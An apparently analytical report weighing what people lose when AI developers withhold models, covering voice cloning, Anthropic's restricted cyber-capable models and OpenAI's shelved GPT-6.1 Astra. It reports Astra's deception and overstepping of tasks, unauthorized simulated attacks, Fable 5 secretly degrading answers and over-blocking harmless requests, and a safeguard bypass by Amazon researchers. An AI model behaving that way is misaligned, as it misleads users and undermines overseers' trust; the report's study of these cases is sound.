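The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, and fake emails or calls to businesses for $30 million. People over 60 filed 14% of the AI complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

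The FBI's only figure specifically for cloned voices is the just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. That is less than 1% of the AI total, but criminals also use cloned voices in other schemes, such as investment videos with fake celebrities and calls that seem to come from a company's boss. For those, the FBI does not separate voices from text and video. It also thinks many victims never realize that AI was involved, because complaints mentioning AI cover only about 7% of investment fraud losses. Losses from voice cloning could therefore be anywhere from a few million dollars to several hundred million.

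The figures show that fraudsters found adequate tools without Voice Engine, but not whether withholding it reduced fraud. They do not identify the tools criminals used, and the FBI gives no totals for AI-related fraud in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can compare the years before and after the announcement.

A release by OpenAI could still have made things worse. OpenAI had far more users than any voice startup and charged less, and people who would never have looked for a cloning service might have tried one inside ChatGPT. If this had increased distress scams by a fifth, reported losses would have risen by about $1 million a year, and actual losses by about $10 million if victims report only a tenth of what they lose. Harassment, fake evidence and election hoaxes would add to the harm but are much harder to express in dollars.

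A product with a spoken consent check, a hidden marker and active monitoring would have been safer than most of what was on sale. If it had drawn honest customers away from services with weak checks, those services might have had to improve or close. This would take time and probably legal pressure, because a safer product alone mostly attracts people who were not going to commit fraud anyway. Consumer Reports thinks that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection rules, and wants regulators to enforce those rules.

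The evidence suggests that withholding Voice Engine from ordinary customers denied them a small benefit and prevented a small amount of harm. The main uncertainty about the harm prevented is how many casual users would have misused a famous and convenient tool.

### People who are losing their speech

This conclusion may not hold for people with ALS. Many consider losing speech one of the worst parts of the disease, according to *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*. The devices that replace their speech usually have a generic voice.

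For people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a year without a suitable voice can be a large part of the time they have left. Most die within two to five years of diagnosis, according to Mehta, Kaye and colleagues (2018) in *Prevalence of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*. Many lose normal speech before then. In *Rate of speech decline in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, people whose disease began in the mouth and throat had a median of about 23 months from first symptoms until they spoke too slowly for normal conversation, and about 32 months until listeners understood less than 85% of what they said. People whose disease began in the limbs usually kept their speech much longer.

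European registries find two to three new ALS cases per 100,000 people a year, according to *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Prevalence Projection in 2040*. At that rate, a country of 340 million, about the size of the United States, would have 6,800 to 10,200 new cases a year. *Communication Support for People with ALS* reports that 80 to 95% of people with the disease eventually cannot meet their daily needs with natural speech, or roughly 450 to 810 of those new cases a month. The true American number may be lower. Mehta and colleagues found 5.2 living patients per 100,000 people in the United States in 2015, compared with seven to nine in Europe, though the American registry misses some cases.

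In the 21 months between OpenAI's announcement and its wider offer of Custom Voices, roughly 9,500 to 17,000 Americans would have reached that point. Most of them had other options or would not have wanted a clone, so OpenAI's delay did not deprive them of a voice. If one in 20 could have used Voice Engine and nothing else, the delay deprived about 480 to 850 people of one. That share is a guess, and the number depends mainly on what the alternatives were like.

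The older alternative is voice banking, in which a patient records many sentences while they can still speak well. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* recommends recording before speech becomes hard to understand. Many patients miss the chance. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System* describes an earlier study of 61 people about to lose their larynx to cancer. The researchers judged 31 of them unsuitable because their voices were already too poor or they did not cooperate well enough. Only 18 completed the recordings, which ran from 210 to 1,400 sentences each. A system that needs 15 seconds of speech could help many of the other 43, particularly if they have an old video.

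*Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025) describes two attempts to make a synthetic voice for Ian Barry, an Australian television director with motor neurone disease (the family of diseases that includes ALS). In 2024, after years of slurred speech, Barry recorded 50 set phrases, and the resulting voice was slurred too. In 2025 Barry's speech pathologist suggested ElevenLabs, which offered its service free because of the diagnosis. ElevenLabs used a short recording made before the illness to produce a voice that Barry recognized. Barry argues that society does not normally withhold useful technology out of fear that someone may misuse it.

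Barry's experience is weak evidence of harm from withholding, because a commercial product cloned Barry's voice for free. Barry's first symptoms appeared in 2008, but nobody mentioned voice banking to Barry until 2024. Barry and El-Wahsh call for earlier referral, which would have helped Barry more than another cloning system. Doctors are also starting to offer cloning before surgery. *Prognostic Value of Primary Total Glossectomy in Tongue Cancer* mentions a pilot that recruited 30 patients with mouth cancer in early 2025, and Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, tested cloning with people about to lose most or all of their tongue.

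Whether a delay causes a permanent loss depends partly on whether the patient has a clear recording of their old voice. A patient who has one can still get that voice back when a cloning tool comes out, though they lose the months in between. But the tool can't help a patient who has no recording and can no longer speak clearly, because there is nothing to clone. A developer that withholds such a system could prevent some of the permanent losses by telling patients to record themselves now.

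OpenAI's present safeguards create a different problem for these patients. A person who cannot speak cannot read the consent sentence aloud, and slurred speech may not match a recording from before the illness. The young patient in OpenAI's pilot, whose doctors used an old school video, would probably fail the check today unless OpenAI made an exception. The tick-box services accept old recordings, which makes them useful to both patients and fraudsters. A hospital or speech clinic could confirm the patient's identity and consent another way, so OpenAI could give approved clinics access without opening the tool to everyone.

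## Models restricted for hacking skill or unsafe behavior

OpenAI's caution with voice cloning protected few people, because anyone could buy a similar product. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models that they considered clearly more capable than what they already sold. Neither attackers nor customers had an equal substitute, so these restrictions could prevent more harm but also deprive customers of more benefits. Anthropic worried mainly about what people might do with its models, while OpenAI worried about what one of its models did without permission.

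| Model | Restricted from | Stated reason | Who could use it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Skill at hacking | 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations | Never public, but a filtered successor came after nine weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Hacking, biological weapons, copying by rivals | Everyone, with some topics blocked | Blocks still in place on Fable 5.2 in November |
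| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 | US export controls | Nobody at first, then some US organizations (Mythos 5 only) | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Deception and exceeding instructions | No customers | Never released, but GPT-6.2 Astra came after 50 days |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other models to reach this level soon, possibly in the hands of people who would not use them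 safely, and it wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

Project Glasswing gave those defenders gated access. The partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software joined them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also donated $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries.

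The most concrete result came from Mozilla, which announced that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview (quoted in Schneier 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The difference of 249 is a rough measure of what Mythos Preview added beyond Opus 4.6, since Mozilla may have put more work into the second scan. Fixing a flaw also prevents harm only if attackers would have found and used it before someone else fixed it, and the number of fixes doesn't measure how often that is true.

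Anthropic's other figures do not measure benefits either. The $100 million is the price of the computing it offered, and defenders may have gained much more or much less than that from using it. Anthropic also estimated that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. If repairs made with the model prevented a thousandth of one year's cost, they would be worth $500 million, but Anthropic did not estimate what share they would prevent.

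People with no interest in hacking also had to wait, because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic reported that it had the highest scores of any model on a range of programming tests. The company acknowledged the "myriad other benefits" of such models and hoped to offer such models to everyone once it had filters that could block the most dangerous output. It did not estimate what those benefits were worth or set a date for general release.

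The wait ended for ordinary programming nine weeks later, when Fable 5 was released, but it has not fully ended for security work. In October Anthropic opened a program through which security teams can apply for three levels of access, and according to Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is available only to vetted organizations. Other models quickly acquire the restricted skill. On one cybersecurity test reported on the same page, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has to restrict each new model that acquires the skill, so security researchers without approval keep losing access to part of what each one can do.

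### Fable 5 and its blocked topics

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on June 9. Everyone could use Fable 5, while Project Glasswing's participants could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for either one, 40% of Mythos Preview's price.

Separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests to Fable 5 that involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a request is flagged, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the classifiers would block some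 harmless requests at first.

An average of 5% can hide large losses for a few users. Anthropic temporarily sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 users are biologists, everyone has the same number of sessions, and all the biologists' sessions go to Opus 4.8. Then only 4% of all sessions go to the older model, but the biologists have lost the new one almost entirely.

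Anthropic's launch announcement contains some evidence of what such users lost. With Mythos 5, the company's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Biologists using Fable 5 usually got answers from Opus 4.8, so this is close to a comparison between the withheld model and its substitute. But Anthropic presented these results as achievements of Mythos 5 and did not estimate what biologists would lose by waiting. It planned to give a small number of biologists access to a version without the biology blocks in the following weeks.

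Most customers could use the new abilities at once. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change to Stripe's code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. One success chosen by the seller is weak evidence of the average gain, but it shows why Anthropic did not want to wait for better classifiers. Later test results also suggest that the blocks do little to reduce performance outside the restricted topics. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. These two are also the same model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

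Fortune (2026) reported on June 10 that Fable 5 deliberately weakened its answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the restriction affected work such as debugging AI code, and researchers worried that they had paid for answers that did not do what they expected. Dean Ball, a research fellow who writes about AI, called the practice "shockingly hostile". By June 11, Fortune (2026) reported, the backlash had led Anthropic to agree to tell users when the restriction applied, though the company kept it in place.

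Notifying users of a restriction is more honest, and it also reduces the loss, because users can turn to a substitute only if they know they need one. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer has no reason to try another model and may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, which can leave them worse off than if Fable 5 had refused. Secrecy offers some protection, because people who can't tell they have been blocked are less likely to look for a way around the block. But that protection comes at the expense of honest researchers, and determined evaders could already learn what to look for from the published system card.

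### The export control directive of June 12

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Many of the people who lost access were therefore Americans whom the order did not cover, and Anthropic could have avoided that part of the loss if it had been able to check nationality.

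The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. If those results are right, the suspension did little to keep attackers from getting what this technique produced, because they could get it from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

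On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign participants in Project Glasswing waited longer than the general public, as Anthropic was still negotiating their access to Mythos 5 when it announced Fable 5's return. Anthropic had chosen these participants because it thought they would use the model to protect important software.

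Some of the losses continued after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the company admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic published no figure for the extra false alarms, or for what its customers lost during the 19 days. Researchers have since used the sudden loss of access to study programmers' output. The damage was probably limited, because few companies could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in the three days they had used it before the order.

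OpenAI also staggered a release in June after a government request. Staggering at least lets some people use the model while the government or the company looks for problems, whereas the order to Anthropic took away access that people already had.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a model called Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

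On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the newer model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against its unauthorized behavior.

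Gated access would have been a poor answer to this problem. Choosing trustworthy users removes much of the danger from a model that is good at hacking, since a hospital's security team, for example, can use it without attacking anyone. But a model that exceeds its instructions or gives a false account of what it has done puts trustworthy users at risk too. Such behavior also reduces the benefit that customers lose when the developer withholds the model, because someone who has to check every step in case the model has overreached saves much less time. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help.

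Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car with brakes that sometimes fail, but added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute cited in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The decision therefore prevented only the harm that GPT-6.1 Astra would have added to what GPT-6 Astra could already do.

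Withholding a model from customers also does nothing to prevent harm from the developer's own use of it. Jackson blames OpenAI for repeatedly failing to contain its models internally, which led to AI agents targeting outside organizations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for models in research, models used by staff, and models sold to customers.

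OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 instead, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better model. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have cost as little to run, a business spending $9,000 a month on such tasks with GPT-6 Astra would have saved at least $6,000 a month, so the delay cost it roughly $3,400 to $9,400. This estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI had several more weeks to improve GPT-6.2 Astra. It also leaves out any damage GPT-6.1 Astra might have done to the business.

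### Whose benefits the companies counted

Anthropic published the value of the credits it gave its partners, the donations it made, and examples of what people with access had done. Mozilla published the number of flaws it had fixed. For people without access, the most useful public figure is the share of Fable 5 sessions that fell back to Opus 4.8, but it does not show how many of the blocked requests were harmless or how much worse the replacement answers were. The reasons OpenAI gave reporters for its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's conduct and did not include an estimate of what customers would miss.

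The imbalance arises because a partner that finds 271 flaws can report them, while a small company that never got the model has nothing to report. Gated access has visible beneficiaries, but those who lose out are still unseen, so a restriction can seem to have large benefits and hardly any drawbacks.

A rough calculation shows that the missing costs may be substantial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that Americans get about $172 billion a year in value from AI tools. If general access to Mythos Preview would have added 1% to that, Americans lost about $300 million in value during the nine weeks before Fable 5 and another $90 million during the 19-day suspension. The 1% is invented. It could be too high, because the typical user would hardly have noticed the difference and few would have paid Mythos Preview's prices. It could also be too low, because the survey behind the estimate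 covered only individual users and not companies like Stripe.

Anthropic could do better than this because it now keeps 30 days of traffic for its most capable models, partly to identify false positives. It could sample blocked requests to estimate how many were harmless and how often Opus 4.8 gave a good enough answer.

### Small defenders and the power to choose

Gated access tends to help organizations that are already powerful. Project Glasswing's first partners included several of the world's largest companies, which could search their own products for flaws before smaller competitors could. A hospital that relies on custom software did not have that option. The developer also decides who counts as a trustworthy defender, which gives it considerable power over an industry that increasingly depends on its models.

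Anthropic replies that the partners maintain much of the software everyone else depends on. A fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs the update, including people who could never have afforded Mythos Preview. Maintainers of open-source software could also apply for access. This is a good answer for widely used software, but not for the hospital with its own code. The defenders' head start is also temporary, and researchers have modeled how long it should last.

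Some small defenders may need time to repair flaws more than they need a model that finds them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, as saying that he spends hours every day on security reports made with AI, many of them very good. Anthropic's $4 million in donations could pay for some of the time needed for repairs, but the company offered 25 times as much in credits for using its own product.

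Jackson agrees with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objects more generally to a private company making it, because the company earns more by having the best model on the market and its competitors may be less careful. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford likewise told the Science Media Centre that such decisions need independent oversight. But the developer usually knows most about its model, and the June directive shows that a government can also make serious mistakes when it has to act quickly. Anthropic itself wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers and a transparent process for government decisions. A regulator could improve on the companies' choices only if it also had to consider the people who go without the model.

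### Foreign open models

If American companies restrict their best models, users may turn to foreign ones with open weights. American safeguards would not cover those users, and the American companies would lose revenue and the chance to observe misuse. The June directive seems especially open to this criticism. It singled out foreign nationals, who have the most reason to choose a foreign supplier if they cannot rely on an American one. And by Anthropic's account, Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws that prompted the order.

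The argument is weaker for Mythos Preview. Estimates of the gap between leading closed models and open ones range from several months to a year, which is enough time to fix many flaws. Anthropic never claimed that its restriction would keep such skills from spreading. Releasing a model can also speed up foreign competitors, because they can train their own models on its answers. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to do this in authoritarian countries, and cited these attempts as one reason for Fable 5's classifiers.

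It is also unclear how many users would choose a foreign model. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the users Jackson mentions promised to switch to Anthropic, another American company. When one developer delays a release, its customers can often go to a domestic rival, so the country loses less than the company does. If the government restricts all the leading American models at once, users become much more likely to choose a foreign open model.

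### Computing power and publicity

Skeptics also suspect that companies describe commercial decisions as safety measures. A developer that lacks the computing power to serve everyone might prefer to call its model dangerous. Anthropic did have capacity problems. When it launched Fable 5, it said subscribers would get the model at no extra cost only until June 22, and would then have to pay for each use until the company had more capacity.

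A shortage of computing power might explain part of the delay with Mythos Preview, which cost two and a half times as much to use as Fable 5. If Anthropic could have served only a tenth of the people who wanted the model, then the safety decision deprived only that tenth, since the rest would have gone without it anyway. But a shortage cannot explain the blocked topics. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so Anthropic saves little computing power by blocking most customers from using it for hacking. It still has to run the classifiers and answer the blocked requests with Opus 4.8.

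Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Willison, an independent software developer, points out that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, as critics of GPT-2 had also argued in 2019. He still found Anthropic's caution justified, and checked one of its claims by tracing the OpenBSD repair to code that was 27 years old. OpenAI did not later observe the misuse it had warned of with GPT-2, but Mythos Preview led software makers to repair real flaws, so outsiders could confirm that the model had the skill Anthropic described.

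Outsiders had much less information about GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI did not release the model and said little about its test results. But publicity was an unlikely motive for the decision, which came the day before OpenAI's annual event for developers. Some customers threatened to leave, and Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A company can also have mixed motives and still be right about the danger. The motive does not change how much people lost by going without the model.

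## Measuring what users lose when access stops

Nobody can observe the work that people would have done with a model they never had. The loss is easier to measure when people suddenly lose access to a model they have used, because researchers can compare what they produce with and without it. This happened to ChatGPT users in Italy in 2023 and to Fable 5 users everywhere in June 2026. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose work leaves a detailed public record.

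### How the comparisons work

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes access for some people and not others. Researchers need such an event because people normally choose their own tools, and those who choose the newest model may differ from everyone else, so a simple comparison between models can mislead. For example, Hua found that on seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, programmers had 91.7% of the code changes they made with Opus 4.8 accepted within a week, but only 89.2% of those they made with Fable 5, the stronger model. When Hua compared only changes by the same person to the same project, about two thirds of the gap disappeared, and chance could explain the rest.

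Difference-in-differences removes a further source of error, which is that everyone's work changes over time. The calculation is:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

Suppose programmers who lose a model drop from 50 finished tasks a week to 44, while programmers who keep their tools drop from 40 to 38 because of a holiday. The estimated effect of losing the model is −6 − (−2), or four fewer tasks a week.

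The method assumes that without the event, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the event. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for periods when the event should have made no difference.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped. Hua searched for this line in pull requests (proposed changes to a project, which are "merged" when accepted) on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Hua found 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the US government's order ended access to it, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

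The affected programmers named Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests while they had it and in under 1% during the suspension, when three quarters of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. In Hua's comparison, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The data therefore fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a gain of about four points. For a programmer who opens five pull requests a day, or 95 in 19 days, losing Fable 5 would have meant about one fewer merge within seven days at the 1.4-point estimate and about four fewer at the top of the interval.

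This comes close to measuring the forgone benefit, because most of these people switched to the next best Claude model. The loss would have looked larger if judged by scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, where Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 11 points.

The placebo test compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had the model. The difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That could be chance, but it is larger than the main estimate, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points.

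Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. Among the 1,208 programmers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). They chose when to switch, so this is weaker evidence about cause, but the interval is much narrower, and its upper end is a gain of only 0.2 points. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%).

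### What merge rates leave out

Before Fable 5 came out, the affected programmers already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the merge rate could have risen by only about seven points. They also usually judged their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their author, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge shows that the author considered the work finished, but not how many hours it took or how hard it was. If Fable 5 let someone finish in one hour what took three with Opus 4.8, and they merged the result either way, the merge rate would show no benefit.

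Faster work should eventually lead to more pull requests, though. The affected programmers opened 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so they did not visibly slow down. These counts are only suggestive because Hua had no reliable comparison group for them.

The short period of access is a more serious problem. Hua suspects that programmers mostly gave Fable 5 tasks that the older model could already do, which is plausible for people who had used it for three days. If programmers need months to learn what a new model is good for, they lose more from a long delay than from this suspension, because a long delay also postpones that learning. After Fable 5 returned, the programmers named it in only 27% of their pull requests. Perhaps they hadn't missed it much, but Anthropic also capped subscribers' use of it until July 7 and had just released another new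 model, Sonnet 5.

The estimate covers only about 7% of the affected programmers' pull requests, because most pull requests did not credit Claude. Including all of them lowered the estimate to 0.5 points, but much of that work had nothing to do with Fable 5. When Hua also weighted each programmer equally, so that the busiest did not dominate, the estimate rose to 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1). This was the only statistically significant version of the suspension estimate, and Hua tried many, so the result could be due to chance. It could also mean that the typical programmer gained more than the busiest ones.

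The study did not cover security work or science, where Anthropic had reported the largest gains. It also left out Project Glasswing's participants, who lost access to Mythos 5 under the same order and probably had more to lose than ordinary programmers.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned four weeks later. Two teams used GitHub records to study the effect on programmers and reached different conclusions.

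Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it. They found no significant change in total output, but less experienced Italians did more. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs or other problems. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT often made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot, though they acknowledge that it may instead have been a distraction.

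Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban and the month after it. The Italians' output, measured in new projects, code updates and pull requests, fell by 6.4%. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

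Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to timing, because a few days of data cannot capture programming cycles. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly estimates show a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban. The teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, so someone who went from ten code updates to five would look unchanged. They also classed every account opened since 2017, about half their sample, as less experienced. Bonabi and colleagues' results seem more informative about the amount of work lost, but the evidence on beginners is still mixed.

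After Italy's ChatGPT ban ended, Italians reviewed code and discussed problems 9.6% more than they had before it began. Bonabi and colleagues treat this increase as a benefit of access, but Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so ordinary access alone can't explain it. Some of the increase may be work they had postponed, in which case the ban delayed that benefit rather than eliminating it.

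The teams even disagree about which substitutes Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues cite launch dates showing that neither had been officially released in Europe. Programmers could pay for GitHub Copilot, which completed code but did not yet hold conversations. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in languages that Copilot supported and languages it did not, so few people seem to have switched to it. Some Italians got around the ban instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, so both studies may understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

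The Italian programmers lost their only, or almost only, general-purpose chatbot after four months of public access. Fable 5's users lost the best model on the market after three days but could still use the next best. The studies used different measures, so 6.4% and 1.4 points are not directly comparable. But the pattern is what we would expect if the loss depends mainly on what people can use instead.

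### Experiments with newer models

Randomized experiments can measure how long a task takes, which merge rates miss. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do realistic tasks with one of 13 models or none. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. In a 2024 experiment by Merali, 300 translators worked 12.3% faster with a model trained on ten times as much computing power, and the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

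Tasks in the later experiment took 26 minutes on average. If a lab withholds a model that is six months ahead of the best substitute, and models speed up work by 8% a year, users lose about one minute per task. Someone who does five such tasks every working day and whose time is worth $50 an hour would lose about $90 a month. That loss is substantial for a heavy user but would hardly affect Hua's merge rate, so both sets of results may be right.

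Having any model at all made a much bigger difference, raising participants' earnings per minute, before bonuses, by 81%. The gains from newer models were unclear on tasks that required several steps with other software, possibly because participants had only a basic chat window.

People using better models did not produce better work, either. On analytical tasks, the strongest models working alone scored more than six points out of seven, but people using them averaged about 4.3, much the same as people using weaker models. If users edit good answers into mediocre ones, they lose little quality when a better model is unavailable. A company that lets the model finish the job alone could lose much more.

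The loss to users also depends on how many developers hold back. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business school cases. Models from three rival companies scored within 6.8 points of each other, while OpenAI's models had improved by about 23 points over two years. These scores don't measure benefits to users, but they suggest that a company's customers lose far less when it alone delays a release than they would if the whole industry paused for two years.

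### What people would accept to give up AI

The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which produced the $172 billion estimate for the United States, covers far more than programming. The method comes from Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. To turn people's yes-or-no answers into a value, the researchers fit a curve to them:

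Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here p is the payment, Λ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the researchers choose α and β to fit the answers. The median is the payment that half the users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, cut off at $500, the highest offer. Since 12% of people refused even $500, the true mean is probably higher. But nobody had to give up access, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake.

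In an earlier round, according to slides by Collis, about 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for one dollar, while 12% would have refused $400. In the 2026 survey, frequent use was the strongest predictor that someone valued AI highly, and people who used AI for work also valued it more.

The surveys allow a rough estimate of what users would lose if the whole industry delayed its releases. The mean value rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. If better models caused all of that increase, users stuck with the models of July 2025 would have been losing about $26 a month each by March, or about $3 billion a month for 115 million people. The real figure is probably lower, because people also got better at using AI and found more uses for it. The loss from one company's delay would be a fraction of this, since its rivals' models kept improving.

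According to the researchers' later update, value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, although Anthropic released Fable 5 in that period. To measure what one new model adds, researchers could offer people money to give up only that model.

### Savings from open models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that wider use of open models would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models did about 80% of the work there, at roughly six times the price of open ones. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would have fallen by about 70% if customers had switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on tests than the closed model they were using. Applying that reduction to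 a market of $35.1 billion gives the $24.8 billion estimate, and other assumptions give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

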